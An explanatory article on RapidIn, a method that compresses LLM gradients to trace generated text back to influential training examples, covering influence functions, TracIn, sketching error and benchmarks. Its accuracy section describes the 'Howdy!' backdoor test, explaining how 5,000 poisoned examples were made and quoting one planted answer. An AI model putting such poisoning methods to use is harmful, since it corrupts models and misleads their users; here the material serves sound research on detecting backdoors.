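# RapidIn: tracing a language model's output to the training examples behind it

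## What does it mean to trace an output to training data, and why is it costly?

RapidIn estimates which training examples most influenced a text that a large language model produced. Lin, Long and colleagues presented it in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which a mid-sized model has several billion. During training, the network processes example texts in small groups, and after each group an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network predicts those texts better. The final weights contain no record of which example caused which change, so a person who sees the model give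 a wrong or alarming answer cannot simply look up its origin.

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. That behaviour may be a single prediction, a whole generated text or an average over a test set. RapidIn traces a generated text, or one token of it, and "query" below means that chosen text.

Such estimates have several uses. An attacker can slip examples into a training set that make the model misbehave whenever a certain word appears in a prompt, and tracing one bad output back may expose the planted texts. Attribution can also help find labelling errors. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a simple attribution method, and tested it on image collections with a tenth of the pictures deliberately mislabelled. A mislabelled picture is usually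 an outlier with a strong influence on its own prediction, so sorting the pictures by that influence moves the errors towards the top of the list, where a person can check them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied attribution to models that become misaligned after training on bad data, and found examples that push the rate of misaligned behaviour up or down. Attribution scores don't explain why an example matters, however, and the reason remained unclear for these examples.

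Another reason to trace outputs is to decide how much to pay data providers. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALinFiK*, proposed paying them in proportion to their data's influence, so a text with 2% of the total influence of the selected data would earn 2% of the budget.

### Loss, gradient and influence

The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6.

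The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers, one per trainable weight. Each number measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. An entry of 3 means that raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.003. To obtain the gradient, software runs a forward pass to compute the prediction and the loss, then a backward pass through the layers to compute each weight's entry. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

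The influence of a training example on a query is an estimate of how much training on the example changed the query's loss. The score is positive when the loss fell, meaning the example made the queried text more probable. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. In these terms, the training data that "led to" an output, as RapidIn puts it, is the data that made the model more likely to write it.

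### Retraining without the example

The most direct way to test a training example's effect is to train the model twice from scratch, once on the full set and once without that example, and compare the two losses on the query. If the loss is higher without the example, the example was helping.

Scoring every example this way takes one extra training run per example, so a set of 10,000 examples needs 10,000 runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, called this "prohibitively slow" even though models were much smaller then.

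The leave-one-out test is also imperfect. Two training runs on identical data end at different weights because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, warn that this noise can drown out the signal in influence scores. Garima and colleagues point out a different problem with copies. If the training set holds five near-identical versions of a text, removing one changes almost nothing, so the test gives each a score near zero even though the five together may have taught the model the whole answer. Leaving one out is still the standard reference, but a method that gives different results is not always wrong.

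### Influence functions

Koh and Liang avoided the retraining by borrowing a tool from robust statistics, the influence function. Suppose that one example counted very slightly more in the training loss than it did. The Anthropic account of the method puts this as adding another copy of the example to the training set. Calculus then gives the resulting shift in the trained weights, with no new training run, and from the shift in the weights follows the change in the query's loss:

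$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $q$ the query, $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss at the trained weights, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure the rise in the query's loss rather than the fall. Dividing the version above by the number of training examples approximates how much the query's loss would rise if $z$ were missing.

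The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and Koh and Liang interpret its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. A single example can hardly move the weights in a steeply curved direction, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but the same push moves them much further in a nearly flat direction. Agreement between the two gradients therefore counts for more in flatter directions.

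On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the formula's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, but large networks meet neither condition.

The Hessian is also too large to form or invert directly. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating its effect on the query's gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that a later approximation, EK-FAC, does this step with very little compute, and that the remaining bottleneck is computing a gradient for every candidate training text.

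### TracIn and the inner product

TracIn does without the Hessian. It starts from what happened during training, where each example moved the weights by a known rule. Write $w$ for the weights before a step of gradient descent on example $z$, $w'$ for the weights after it, and $\eta$ for the step size. Three lines give the result:

$$w' - w = -\eta \, \nabla L(z, w)$$

$$L(q, w') \approx L(q, w) + \nabla L(q, w) \cdot (w' - w)$$

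$$L(q, w) - L(q, w') \approx \eta \, \nabla L(q, w) \cdot \nabla L(z, w)$$

The top line is the gradient descent rule. The middle line is the usual straight-line approximation, which is good when the step is small. Substituting the top line into the middle one gives the bottom line. Its left side is the fall in the query's loss, and its right side is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

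We can check the sign with a model that has two weights, both starting at 0. It predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from two inputs, and its loss is half the squared error. The query has inputs (1, 0) and target 1. The model predicts 0, so the query's loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, 0). We then take one step of size 0.1 on each of three possible training examples, starting from zero weights each time.

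| Training example | Its gradient | Inner product with the query's gradient | Estimated fall in query loss | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs (1, 1), target 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| inputs (1, 1), target −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.1 | −0.105 |
| inputs (0, 1), target 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With target 1, the step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1), which raises the query's prediction to 0.1 and lowers its loss to 0.405. With target −1, the same inputs move the weights in the opposite direction, and the loss rises to 0.605. The example with inputs (0, 1) changes only the second weight, which the query does not use, so the query's loss stays the same. A positive inner product therefore goes with a fall in loss. The estimates are slightly off because the straight-line approximation ignores the loss's curvature.

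TracIn's full score for an example is the sum of these terms over every step that used the example. That would require the weights at each of those steps, which nobody keeps. Garima and colleagues therefore add up the terms over a handful of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, w_i) \cdot \nabla L(q, w_i)$$

Using a single checkpoint and dropping the step size leaves only the inner product $\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$. The German organisation appliedAI notes that the influence function also reduces to this inner product if the Hessian is replaced with the identity matrix.

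When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, all the training 7s appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm. TracIn also leaves it out, but it does not need training to have converged, and it found more of the errors than influence functions did in the tests with mislabelled pictures.

Using only the final checkpoint also introduces a bias. By the end of training, the model predicts many of its examples well, so their gradients have shrunk, and a text the model learned a lot from early on can get a low score. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Garima and colleagues say that the exact formula should change with the training algorithm, though they expect the checkpoint version to keep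 its form.

### What the gradients cost

Each gradient contains one number for every trainable weight, so in a model with 7 billion trainable weights, even a one-sentence training example has a gradient of 7 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, that takes up 14 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. The gradients for 10,000 examples take up about 140 terabytes. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure to show that the plain approach is infeasible. The texts themselves, at around a kilobyte each, would take up about ten megabytes. Every query also has to be compared with every stored gradient, and a disk that delivers five gigabytes a second would need nearly eight hours to read them all once.

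These figures are for training all the weights. Many developers instead fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Attribution can then use only the gradients of those matrices, which are far shorter, though their total size is still large when the training set is large.

One can also store nothing and recompute the gradients for each query, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for every example. A hundred queries against 10,000 examples would take a million backward passes. appliedAI compares computing the gradients for one query to a full round of training with one example per step. This is slower than ordinary training, which processes many examples at once and needs only their combined gradient. If a model saw its training data only once, answering one query about that data could therefore take longer than the training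 did.

Processing many queries together reduces the computation per query, because the software can compute each training gradient once and use it for all of them before discarding it. This works for a researcher with a fixed list of questions, but it helps little when someone is investigating a faulty model and chooses each query after seeing the answer to the last.

In the formula, the gradient of a training example does not depend on the query, so a single pass over the training set could serve every later query if the gradients were small enough to store. RapidIn makes them small enough by compressing each one more than 200,000-fold.

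### Why searching for similar text is not enough

Text search takes far less computation than any of this. BM25, a standard ranking formula from search engines, ignores word order and scores each text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a separate neural network to turn each text into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and returns those nearest the query. It can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. In their usual form, neither technique takes a gradient of the model under study, and BM25 does not use the model at all.

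A text search finds training examples that resemble the output, whether or not they changed the model. If the model already predicted an example almost perfectly before training on it, the example's gradient is close to zero and training on it barely changes the model, even if it matches the query word for word. A search on inputs would also rank two of the two-weight model's training examples equally because their inputs are identical, even though training on one lowers the query's loss and training on the other raises it.

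Influence can also run between texts that look unalike. In an example from *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a gradient-based attribution method of the same name, a model has read in one text that the largest pyramid is in Giza and in another that Giza is a city in Egypt. It may then correctly name the country with the largest pyramid, although no single training text states the answer. To save computation, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sometimes used a word-matching filter and computed influence only for the 10,000 best matches. The paper acknowledges that this filter throws out the abstract connections between texts with few words in common, which were among the most interesting things to look for.

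BM25 also ranks the training examples the same way for every model, but their influence depends on what each model has already learned and how it learns. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the most influential examples differed between models trained on the same data.

The clearest evidence that a training text can resemble an output without influencing it much is a removal experiment in *TRAK*. *TRAK* took questions that a small language model answered correctly and removed different sets of training texts: those with the highest attribution scores, those most similar to the question by BM25, or those that stated the fact outright. Removing the texts with the highest attribution scores changed the model's answers substantially, while removing either of the other sets, even the texts that stated the fact, had little effect.

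A search engine is therefore a good way to find a document that supports a claim, and it needs no access to the model. Finding what made the model produce the claim requires a method that depends on the model. The two kinds of ranking sometimes agree. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled comparison on grammatical patterns and simple facts, found that BM25 recovered the relevant training data perfectly for one pattern and matched the best attribution method on another, but did worse than the best attribution method in all other cases.

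## How does RapidIn compress, store and search gradients?

RapidIn works in two stages. In the caching stage, it goes through the training set once and stores a compressed gradient, which Lin and colleagues call a RapidGrad, for every example. In the retrieval stage, it compresses the query's gradient in the same way and compares it with all the stored ones. The public code, huawei-lin's *RapidIn*, runs the stages separately, so a user can build the cache once and reuse it for new queries.

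The score is TracIn's inner product at a single checkpoint, the finished model. *DMin* (Lin, Lao and Zhao, 2024), which adapts the approach to image generators, multiplies this product by the number of passes through the training data and the average step size. These factors scale every example's score equally, so they do not change the ranking.

### Computing and normalising the gradient

For each training example, the software computes the gradient and joins the entries for all trainable weights into one list. The repository's example uses Llama 2 7B, which has about 6.7 billion weights, so the list has about 6.7 billion entries if all the weights are trainable.

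Some layers can have much larger gradients than others. If the entries for one layer are a hundred times larger in both the training gradient and the query gradient, their products are ten thousand times larger, and the score depends on almost nothing else. Lin and colleagues treat such extreme weights and gradients as a possible reason why influence estimates are fragile in deep networks. For models trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) or a similar restraint, they rescale the gradient layer by layer before compressing it:

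$$\hat g_\ell = \frac{g_\ell}{\lVert g_\ell \rVert_2}$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, and the L2 norm $\lVert g_\ell \rVert_2$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each layer's part now has length 1. The inner product of two such gradients is the sum of one cosine per layer, so each layer contributes between $-1$ and $1$ to the score.

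*DMin* tested normalisation on image models, although it rescales the whole gradient at once rather than each layer separately. For one model's flower pictures, an average of 89% of the five top-ranked training examples came from the flower collection with normalisation, compared with 13% without it. For a larger model, the figures were 91% and 90%. The test only checks whether the top examples come from the same collection as the prompt, because retraining models of this size was impractical. The results are therefore better evidence that normalisation helps find related examples than that it helps measure their effect on the model more accurately.

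Normalisation also discards the size of each layer's gradient. Gradients of (3, 4) and (0.003, 0.004) both become (0.6, 0.8), although a step of plain gradient descent on the first moves the weights a thousand times further. An example that the model already predicted almost perfectly can therefore score as highly as one that changed it a lot. This partly offsets TracIn's bias against examples learned early, but the score now measures how closely the directions of the two gradients match and no longer estimates the fall in the query's loss.

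### Shuffling billions of entries

RapidIn shuffles the list before adding up its entries in groups. Neighbouring entries come from the same weight matrix and may have similar sizes, so without shuffling, a few groups could hold most of the large entries, which would make the result less accurate. RapidIn uses the same new order for every gradient so that matching entries still line up.

The usual way to do this is to store a permutation, a list of the new position of every entry. *DMin* does so for a model with 2 billion weights, and the list takes up 7.45 GB. A model with 6.7 billion weights has too many positions for four-byte integers, which only go up to about 4.3 billion. At eight bytes each, the positions would take up 54 GB, twice as much as a gradient stored at four bytes per entry.

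RapidIn avoids the full permutation by arranging the list as a table and shuffling whole rows and columns. A square table with 6.7 billion entries has about 82,000 rows and 82,000 columns, so shuffling both needs only two lists of about 82,000 positions each. The code repeats the shuffling 20 times by default. Even if each repetition has its own row and column orders, all the lists together take up about 13 MB.

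Repeating the shuffles helps only if the table changes shape between repetitions. Suppose the numbers 1 to 8 are arranged in two rows of four. However often we shuffle the rows and columns, the numbers 1 to 4 stay together in one row, because any series of these shuffles has the same effect as one row shuffle and one column shuffle. If we read the numbers off and rearrange them in four rows of two, the next shuffle can separate 1 to 4.

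### Random signs and group sums

After the shuffle, RapidIn multiplies each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. It uses the same signs for every gradient. It then cuts the list into $K$ groups of equal length and sums each group. The $K$ sums form the RapidGrad. With the default $K$ of 65,536, each sum combines about 103,000 entries of a full Llama 2 7B gradient. If the length of the list isn't a multiple of $K$, zeros can fill the gap, as in *DMin*.

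These steps closely follow *OPORP* (Li and Li, 2023), short for "one permutation + one random projection". OPORP is a variant of count-sketch, a data structure from 2004 that assigns each entry to one of $K$ bins at random, gives it a random sign and adds up each bin. Unlike count-sketch, whose bins vary in size, OPORP shuffles the list and cuts it into equal pieces. Li and Li mainly had in mind lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, such as those used in embedding search. They considered it often practical to store a permutation of a billion entries, but expected much longer lists to need approximations.

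A general random projection would multiply the gradient by a matrix with one row for every weight and one column for every output number. With 6.7 billion weights and 65,536 outputs, that matrix would take about 1.8 million GB at four bytes per entry. RapidIn needs one sign per weight, which takes about 0.84 GB at one bit each, and it uses each gradient entry in only one sum.

### A small example

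The gradients $u$ = (2, 0, 1, −1, 0, 3, 1, 0) and $v$ = (1, 1, 0, −2, 0, 2, 1, 1) have eight entries each and an inner product of 11. To compress each gradient to four numbers, we put its entries in the order 3, 6, 1, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, multiply them by the same eight random signs and add each consecutive pair. We skip normalisation to keep the numbers whole.

| Step | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
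|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ after the shuffle | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| $v$ after the shuffle | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Random signs | +, − | −, + | +, + | −, + |
| Compressed $u$ | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Compressed $v$ | −2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The inner product of the compressed lists is 4 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 10, close to the true value of 11.

The error comes from multiplying entries from different positions. In pair 1, multiplying the two sums gives the matching products we want, 1 × 0 and 3 × 2, but also the unwanted products 1 × 2 and 3 × 0. A matching product keeps its correct sign because both entries are multiplied by the same random sign, and (−1) × (−1) = 1. The entries in an unwanted product have independent random signs, so the product is equally likely to be added or subtracted.

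With this shuffle, the unwanted products shift the answer by 2 in pair 1, by 2 in pair 2 and by 3 in pair 4, each up or down with equal probability. The eight equally likely answers are 4, 8, 8, 10, 12, 14, 14 and 18. Their average is 11, but six of them are further from 11 than our 10 was.

### How large is the error?

Li and Li prove that the compressed inner product is right on average for lists of any length. They also derive its variance, the average squared error. With random signs of +1 and −1, it is:

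$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{K}\left(a^2 + \sum_i u_i^2 \sum_i v_i^2 - 2\sum_i u_i^2 v_i^2\right)\frac{D-K}{D-1}$$

Here $a$ is the true inner product and $D$ is the length of the original lists. In the small example, the formula gives a variance of about 32 over all possible shuffles and signs, or a typical error of 5.6, so four numbers are too few for a reliable estimate.

With a real gradient, $K$ is much larger. Suppose that two gradients have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is close to zero, as we would expect for unrelated texts. The term $a^2$ is then almost zero, and the product of the two sums of squares is 1. The last sum is tiny unless a few entries dominate both gradients, and the final fraction is almost 1 because $D$ is much larger than $K$. The variance is therefore about $1/K$, and the typical error is its square root:

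$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{65{,}536}} = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.004$$

The typical error is about 1/256 whether the original gradient has 4 million entries or 7 billion. Layer-wise normalisation has little effect on the relative error. With $L$ layers, the score can range from $-L$ to $L$ and its typical error is $L/256$, so the average cosine per layer still has a typical error of about 1/256.

An error of 0.004 is small for one comparison, but a search makes tens of thousands. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, we'd expect the largest among 57,000 unrelated examples to be about 0.017. A training example with a true cosine of 0.1 would stand out, but one with a cosine of 0.01 could rank below many unrelated examples. Halving the error takes four times as many numbers per example. With about a million numbers per example, the error falls to about 0.001, but the cache becomes 16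 times larger.

*DMin* shows that the necessary size can vary greatly. For a fully trained image model with 2 billion weights, searching with 4,096 numbers per gradient found the right collection almost as well as searching with a million. For a small model that generates handwritten digits, raising the size from 4,096 to 65,536 numbers increased the share of correct results among the top five from 44% to 80%.

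The formula also shows why the multipliers should be exactly +1 and −1. In the small example, these signs leave the matching products unchanged. Multipliers drawn from a normal distribution, which random projections often use, would change the size of those products, and in this procedure they would add an error that does not shrink as $K$ grows.

RapidIn's lower-compute shuffle still gives an estimate that is correct on average, because the random signs cancel the unwanted products however the entries are grouped. But the variance formula assumes a fully random permutation, so a poor shuffle could leave large entries in the same group and make the error larger than 1/256.

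Li and Li also recommend dividing by the lengths of the compressed lists, which corrects for random changes in length during compression. RapidIn normalises only before compression. The extra step would cut the typical error to about a seventh for two gradients with a cosine of 0.9, but it would make almost no difference for nearly unrelated gradients. It would therefore do little to keep unrelated texts from ranking above a weakly related one.

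### Where the 200,000-fold figure comes from

Lin and colleagues report that RapidIn compresses gradients more than 200,000-fold. A full Llama 2 7B gradient takes up about 27 GB at four bytes per entry, while a RapidGrad of 65,536 numbers takes up 131 KB at two bytes each, a ratio of about 206,000. The RapidGrad has about 103,000 times fewer entries, and storing each in two bytes instead of four accounts for the remaining factor of two.

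For 57,000 examples, the uncompressed gradients would take up about 1.5 million GB, and the RapidGrads take up about 7.5 GB. This is consistent with the repository, which asks for at least 8 GB of free disk space for a dataset of this size. Pan and colleagues used the same $K$ and number of shuffles on 57,000 examples and measured 7.5 GB with a 0.5-billion-weight model and 9.8 GB with a 2-billion-weight model. They do not explain the increase, although the size of a RapidGrad should not depend on the model.

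This ratio applies only to a gradient over all the weights. The example in the huawei-lin repository loads a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices, and normally only the adapter then has a gradient to compress. *DMin* describes the same rule for image models with adapters.

A common small adapter for Llama 2 7B adds matrices of rank 8 (eight numbers wide) in two places in each of the 32 layers. It has about 4.2 million trainable weights, so its gradient takes 17 MB at four bytes per entry. A RapidGrad is 128 times smaller than this gradient, rather than 200,000 times. Without compression, 57,000 such gradients would need nearly 1,000 GB, which is inconvenient but fits on a single large disk.

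*DMin* found a similar gap in compression ratios between adapters and full models. When it reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers, the full gradients of its largest model shrank about 30,000-fold, but those of an adapter for the same model shrank only 18-fold. A compression ratio for RapidIn is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were trainable.

### Searching the cache

For a query, RapidIn treats the prompt and chosen output like a training example. It computes the gradient, then normalises it, shuffles it, applies the signs and sums it, exactly as it did for the cached gradients. If the shuffle or the signs were different, the entries of the query and cached gradients would no longer correspond, and the scores would be random noise.

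RapidIn then takes the inner product of the query's RapidGrad with every stored one. For 57,000 examples, this takes about 3.7 billion multiplications, fewer than processing one token with a model that has 7 billion weights. At five gigabytes a second, a disk can read the whole cache in about 1.5 seconds. By default, the code returns the 1,000 examples with the highest scores.

Caching and retrieval can both run on several GPUs. During caching, each GPU can work on different training examples because one example's gradient does not depend on another's. During retrieval, each GPU scores a share of the cached RapidGrads, and the CPU gathers the scores. The code can also free GPU memory by moving gradients to the computer's main memory.

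Compression reduces storage and search time, but not the work of computing each gradient. Adding an example to an existing cache requires computing only one more gradient, but further training changes the model's weights, so the cached gradients no longer match the model.

### Influence on a single token

Only one word in a generated answer may need an explanation, such as a wrong name. Token-wise influence is the influence of a training example on that token, given the text before it. The repository offers this as an option that is off by default.

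The method relies on the loss of a text being a sum over its tokens. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ of the query $q$, then the whole loss is $L(q) = \sum_t \ell_t$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence score of a training example $z$ splits in the same way:

$$\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z) = \sum_t \nabla \ell_t \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

If the loss is instead an average over the tokens, each term is divided by the number of tokens. The split still holds after compression. Shuffling, changing signs and adding up groups all preserve sums, so the RapidGrads of the tokens add up to the RapidGrad of the whole text, apart from rounding.

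After normalisation, the token scores may no longer add up to the score for the whole text. Suppose a text has two tokens, whose gradients in one layer are (10, 0) and (−1, 0). The gradient for the whole text is their sum, (9, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). If the training example's normalised gradient is also (1, 0), the whole text scores 1. Normalising the tokens separately gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their scores are 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

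Dividing both token gradients by 9, the length of the whole text's gradient, gives scores of 1.11 and −0.11, which again add up to the whole text's score of 1. Normalising each token's gradient separately still lets a user rank training examples for one chosen token. But it doesn't show how much each token contributed to the whole answer's score, because a token with a tiny gradient can score as high as any other.

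Token-wise queries can use the existing cache because only the query's gradient changes. But each token needs its own gradient, so scoring every token of a 100-token answer takes about 100 backward passes and 100 searches, compared with one of each for the whole answer.

One can also split the training example's gradient by token to see which part of the text mattered. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* does this, but warns that a token's score does not measure the effect of that token alone. For instance, a network can gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark, which may then get a high score even though changing another word would have mattered more. Each score also appears at the position before the predicted token. If a training text is influential because the model learned to predict "George" in "President George Washington",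 the high score appears at "President".

Splitting the query's loss avoids that problem, because each term concerns the probability of one token. However, each term treats the earlier tokens of the answer as fixed. If a training example led the model to begin a sentence in a way that made the wrong name likely, its influence would show up in the scores for those earlier words.

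## How fast and accurate was RapidIn in its authors' tests?

Lin and colleagues report that RapidIn estimates the influence of the training data on a generated text within minutes, a speedup of more than 6,326-fold. They tested it on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, against five other ways of choosing training examples: random choice, BM25, embedding similarity, TracIn and the influence function. They found that random choice and BM25 did poorly but embedding similarity did reasonably well, which makes the accuracy results harder to interpret than the speedup.

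### What the speedup means for a user

Lin and colleagues report the 6,326-fold speedup for the retrieval stage, which starts from gradients already in the cache. If a search took one minute, a method 6,326 times slower would need about 4.4 days.

A user also has to build the cache. Let $C$ be the time needed to compute a gradient for every training example, and $r$ the time for one search. A method that stores nothing takes $nC$ for $n$ separate queries, while RapidIn takes $C + nr$. If we assume that $C$ is 6,326 times $r$, the speedup over the whole job is:

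$$\frac{nC}{C + nr} = \frac{6{,}326\,n}{6{,}326 + n}$$

| Number of queries | Speedup including the cache |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 864 |
| 10,000 | 3,875 |

Under this assumption, RapidIn saves no time on the first query but takes less total time from the second query on. Shuffling and writing the gradients adds some time to the caching pass, but even if it doubled that time, RapidIn would be ahead by the third query. It would overtake an influence function sooner, because an influence function also has to estimate the effect of the inverse Hessian for each query. The advantage disappears when all the queries can be processed together in one pass.

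The run takes minutes, but reading and comparing the stored gradients should take only seconds, so other steps probably account for most of the time. The software also has to load the model, compute the query's gradient and shuffle it 20 times. At five gigabytes a second, loading a model with 70 billion weights takes about half a minute.

### Memory on a 70-billion-weight model

Lin and colleagues report that RapidIn ran on Llama 2 70B, but the influence function and TracIn ran out of memory. At two bytes each, the model's weights take up 140 GB, and computing gradients takes more. The huawei-lin code can load the weights at four bits each, which cuts their size to about 35 GB.

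RapidIn saves memory when comparing gradients, but not when computing them, because it compresses each gradient only after computing it. Comparing two uncompressed gradients normally requires holding both in memory, which takes 280 GB for a 70-billion-weight model if all the weights are trainable. Influence functions usually also need other lists of numbers, each as long as a gradient, to approximate the inverse Hessian. RapidIn needs only one full gradient at a time, and a compressed copy takes a fraction of a megabyte.

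With a LoRA adapter, these gradients are much shorter, and the model itself takes up most of the memory. Whether TracIn fits on a given machine therefore also depends on which weights are trainable and how many gradients the software keeps at once. RapidIn could run where those two implementations ran out of memory, but another implementation of TracIn's formula might need less.

### The Howdy test

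To measure accuracy, researchers need queries for which they know the right training examples. They can create such queries by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently when a trigger word appears. The training file in the huawei-lin repository combines the 52,000 Alpaca examples with 5,000 backdoor examples that use the trigger "Howdy!". When the trained model gives a backdoor answer, a good attribution method should rank the backdoor examples above the ordinary ones.

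Pan and colleagues, who include three of RapidIn's four authors, describe making 5,000 such examples for a dataset of the same size. They gave ChatGPT an Alpaca question with its answer and told it to rewrite the answer, at about the same length, as science fiction that was "impossible, contrary, wrong, and ridiculous". They then put "Howdy!" in front of the question. In one planted example, the answer to a request for three tips for staying healthy is to eat food from glowing rocks, float regularly and never sleep in case aliens attack.

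The repository also includes three test queries: an answer from the backdoor, a copy of a training example, and a question with an answer that appears in the RapidIn paper. The copy is a simple check of the software. Its gradient should match that of the original training example, so after normalisation the cosine in every layer is 1, the maximum. Compression adds a typical error of only about 0.006 to the average cosine, so the original should rank first unless the training set contains near-copies of it.

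### Scoring a ranking with auPRC and auROC

auROC and auPRC are two common scores for a ranking with known right answers. auROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of planted examples found against the share of ordinary examples wrongly included as we move down the list.

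auPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the examples so far that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted examples found so far. A usual way to calculate the area is to note the precision at each planted example and take the average.

Suppose that a ranking contains five examples, two planted (P) and three ordinary (O):

| Ranking, best first | auROC | Precision at each P | auPRC |
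|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, O, O, O | 1 | 1/1, 2/2 | 1 |
| P, O, O, P, O | 0.67 | 1/1, 2/4 | 0.75 |
| O, P, P, O, O | 0.67 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0.58 |

Pairing each planted example with each ordinary one gives six pairs. In both the second and third rankings, the planted example ranks above the ordinary one in four of the six pairs, so the two rankings have the same auROC. The second has a higher auPRC because its top result is a planted example. This matters to someone who reads only the first few results.

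A random ranking has an expected auROC of 0.5, whatever the mix of examples. Its auPRC is close to the share of planted examples, which in the full Howdy test is 5,000 out of 57,000, or about 0.09. An auPRC of 0.5 would therefore be far better than chance in that test.

A high auROC can also hide many errors when most examples are ordinary. Suppose that every planted example has a true cosine of 0.01 with the query, every ordinary example has a cosine of 0, and compression adds independent bell-curve errors. The size of the compressed gradient, $K$, then determines how well RapidIn can separate the two groups:

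| $K$ | Expected auROC | Planted examples among the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.67 | 21% |
| 65,536 | 0.96 | 73% |
| 1,048,576 | 1.00 | 100% |

In a calculation that assumes an unusually weak signal, RapidIn's default size of 65,536 gives an auROC that looks excellent, even though more than a quarter of the top 5,000 examples are wrong. With a true cosine of 0.1, the same size would separate the groups almost perfectly.

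### Why BM25 fails and embedding similarity succeeds

BM25 probably did poorly because the word shared by all the planted examples, "Howdy", is not rare enough to get much weight. It appears in 5,000 of the 57,000 examples. Under a standard version of the formula, a word found in only 50 examples has three times the weight. A question about health can therefore match ordinary examples about health more strongly than planted examples about other subjects.

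Pan and colleagues' planted examples make this problem worse. The researchers based them on Alpaca questions and kept the originals in the dataset, so each planted question has an ordinary counterpart with nearly the same words. In their later test, the top 5,000 examples from BM25 included 575 planted ones, compared with 439 for random choice.

Embedding similarity performed reasonably well, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the queries and planted examples sharing both the trigger and similar content. A text full of aliens and spacecraft is easy to tell apart from ordinary advice, whether or not it influenced the model. A method could therefore score well on this test by detecting resemblance rather than influence.

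*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger advantage for similarity in another backdoor test. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-weight models on data containing one, three or five triggers, then checked whether each method matched a query to training examples with the same trigger. Their similarity method compares the model's internal representations of two texts instead of using a separate embedding network. The "Hessian-free" method takes the plain inner product of gradients, while LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse Hessian in different ways.

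| Model and number of triggers | Hessian-free | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2, three | 32.7% | 37.0% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2, five | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Mistral, one | 82.0% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Mistral, three | 39.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Mistral, five | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 95.7% |

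The experiment left out RapidIn's layer-wise normalisation and compression, so these results do not measure RapidIn's accuracy. They do show that similarity-based methods can beat gradient-based ones by a wide margin at finding texts with the same trigger.

### What TracIn and the influence function add to the comparison

Comparisons with TracIn and with the influence function test different parts of RapidIn. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that RapidIn, like TracIn, avoids the inverse Hessian. If TracIn uses the same single checkpoint, any difference between their rankings must therefore come from RapidIn's normalisation or compression. If the rankings agree, those steps preserve the ranking, but both methods could still be wrong about what influenced the model.

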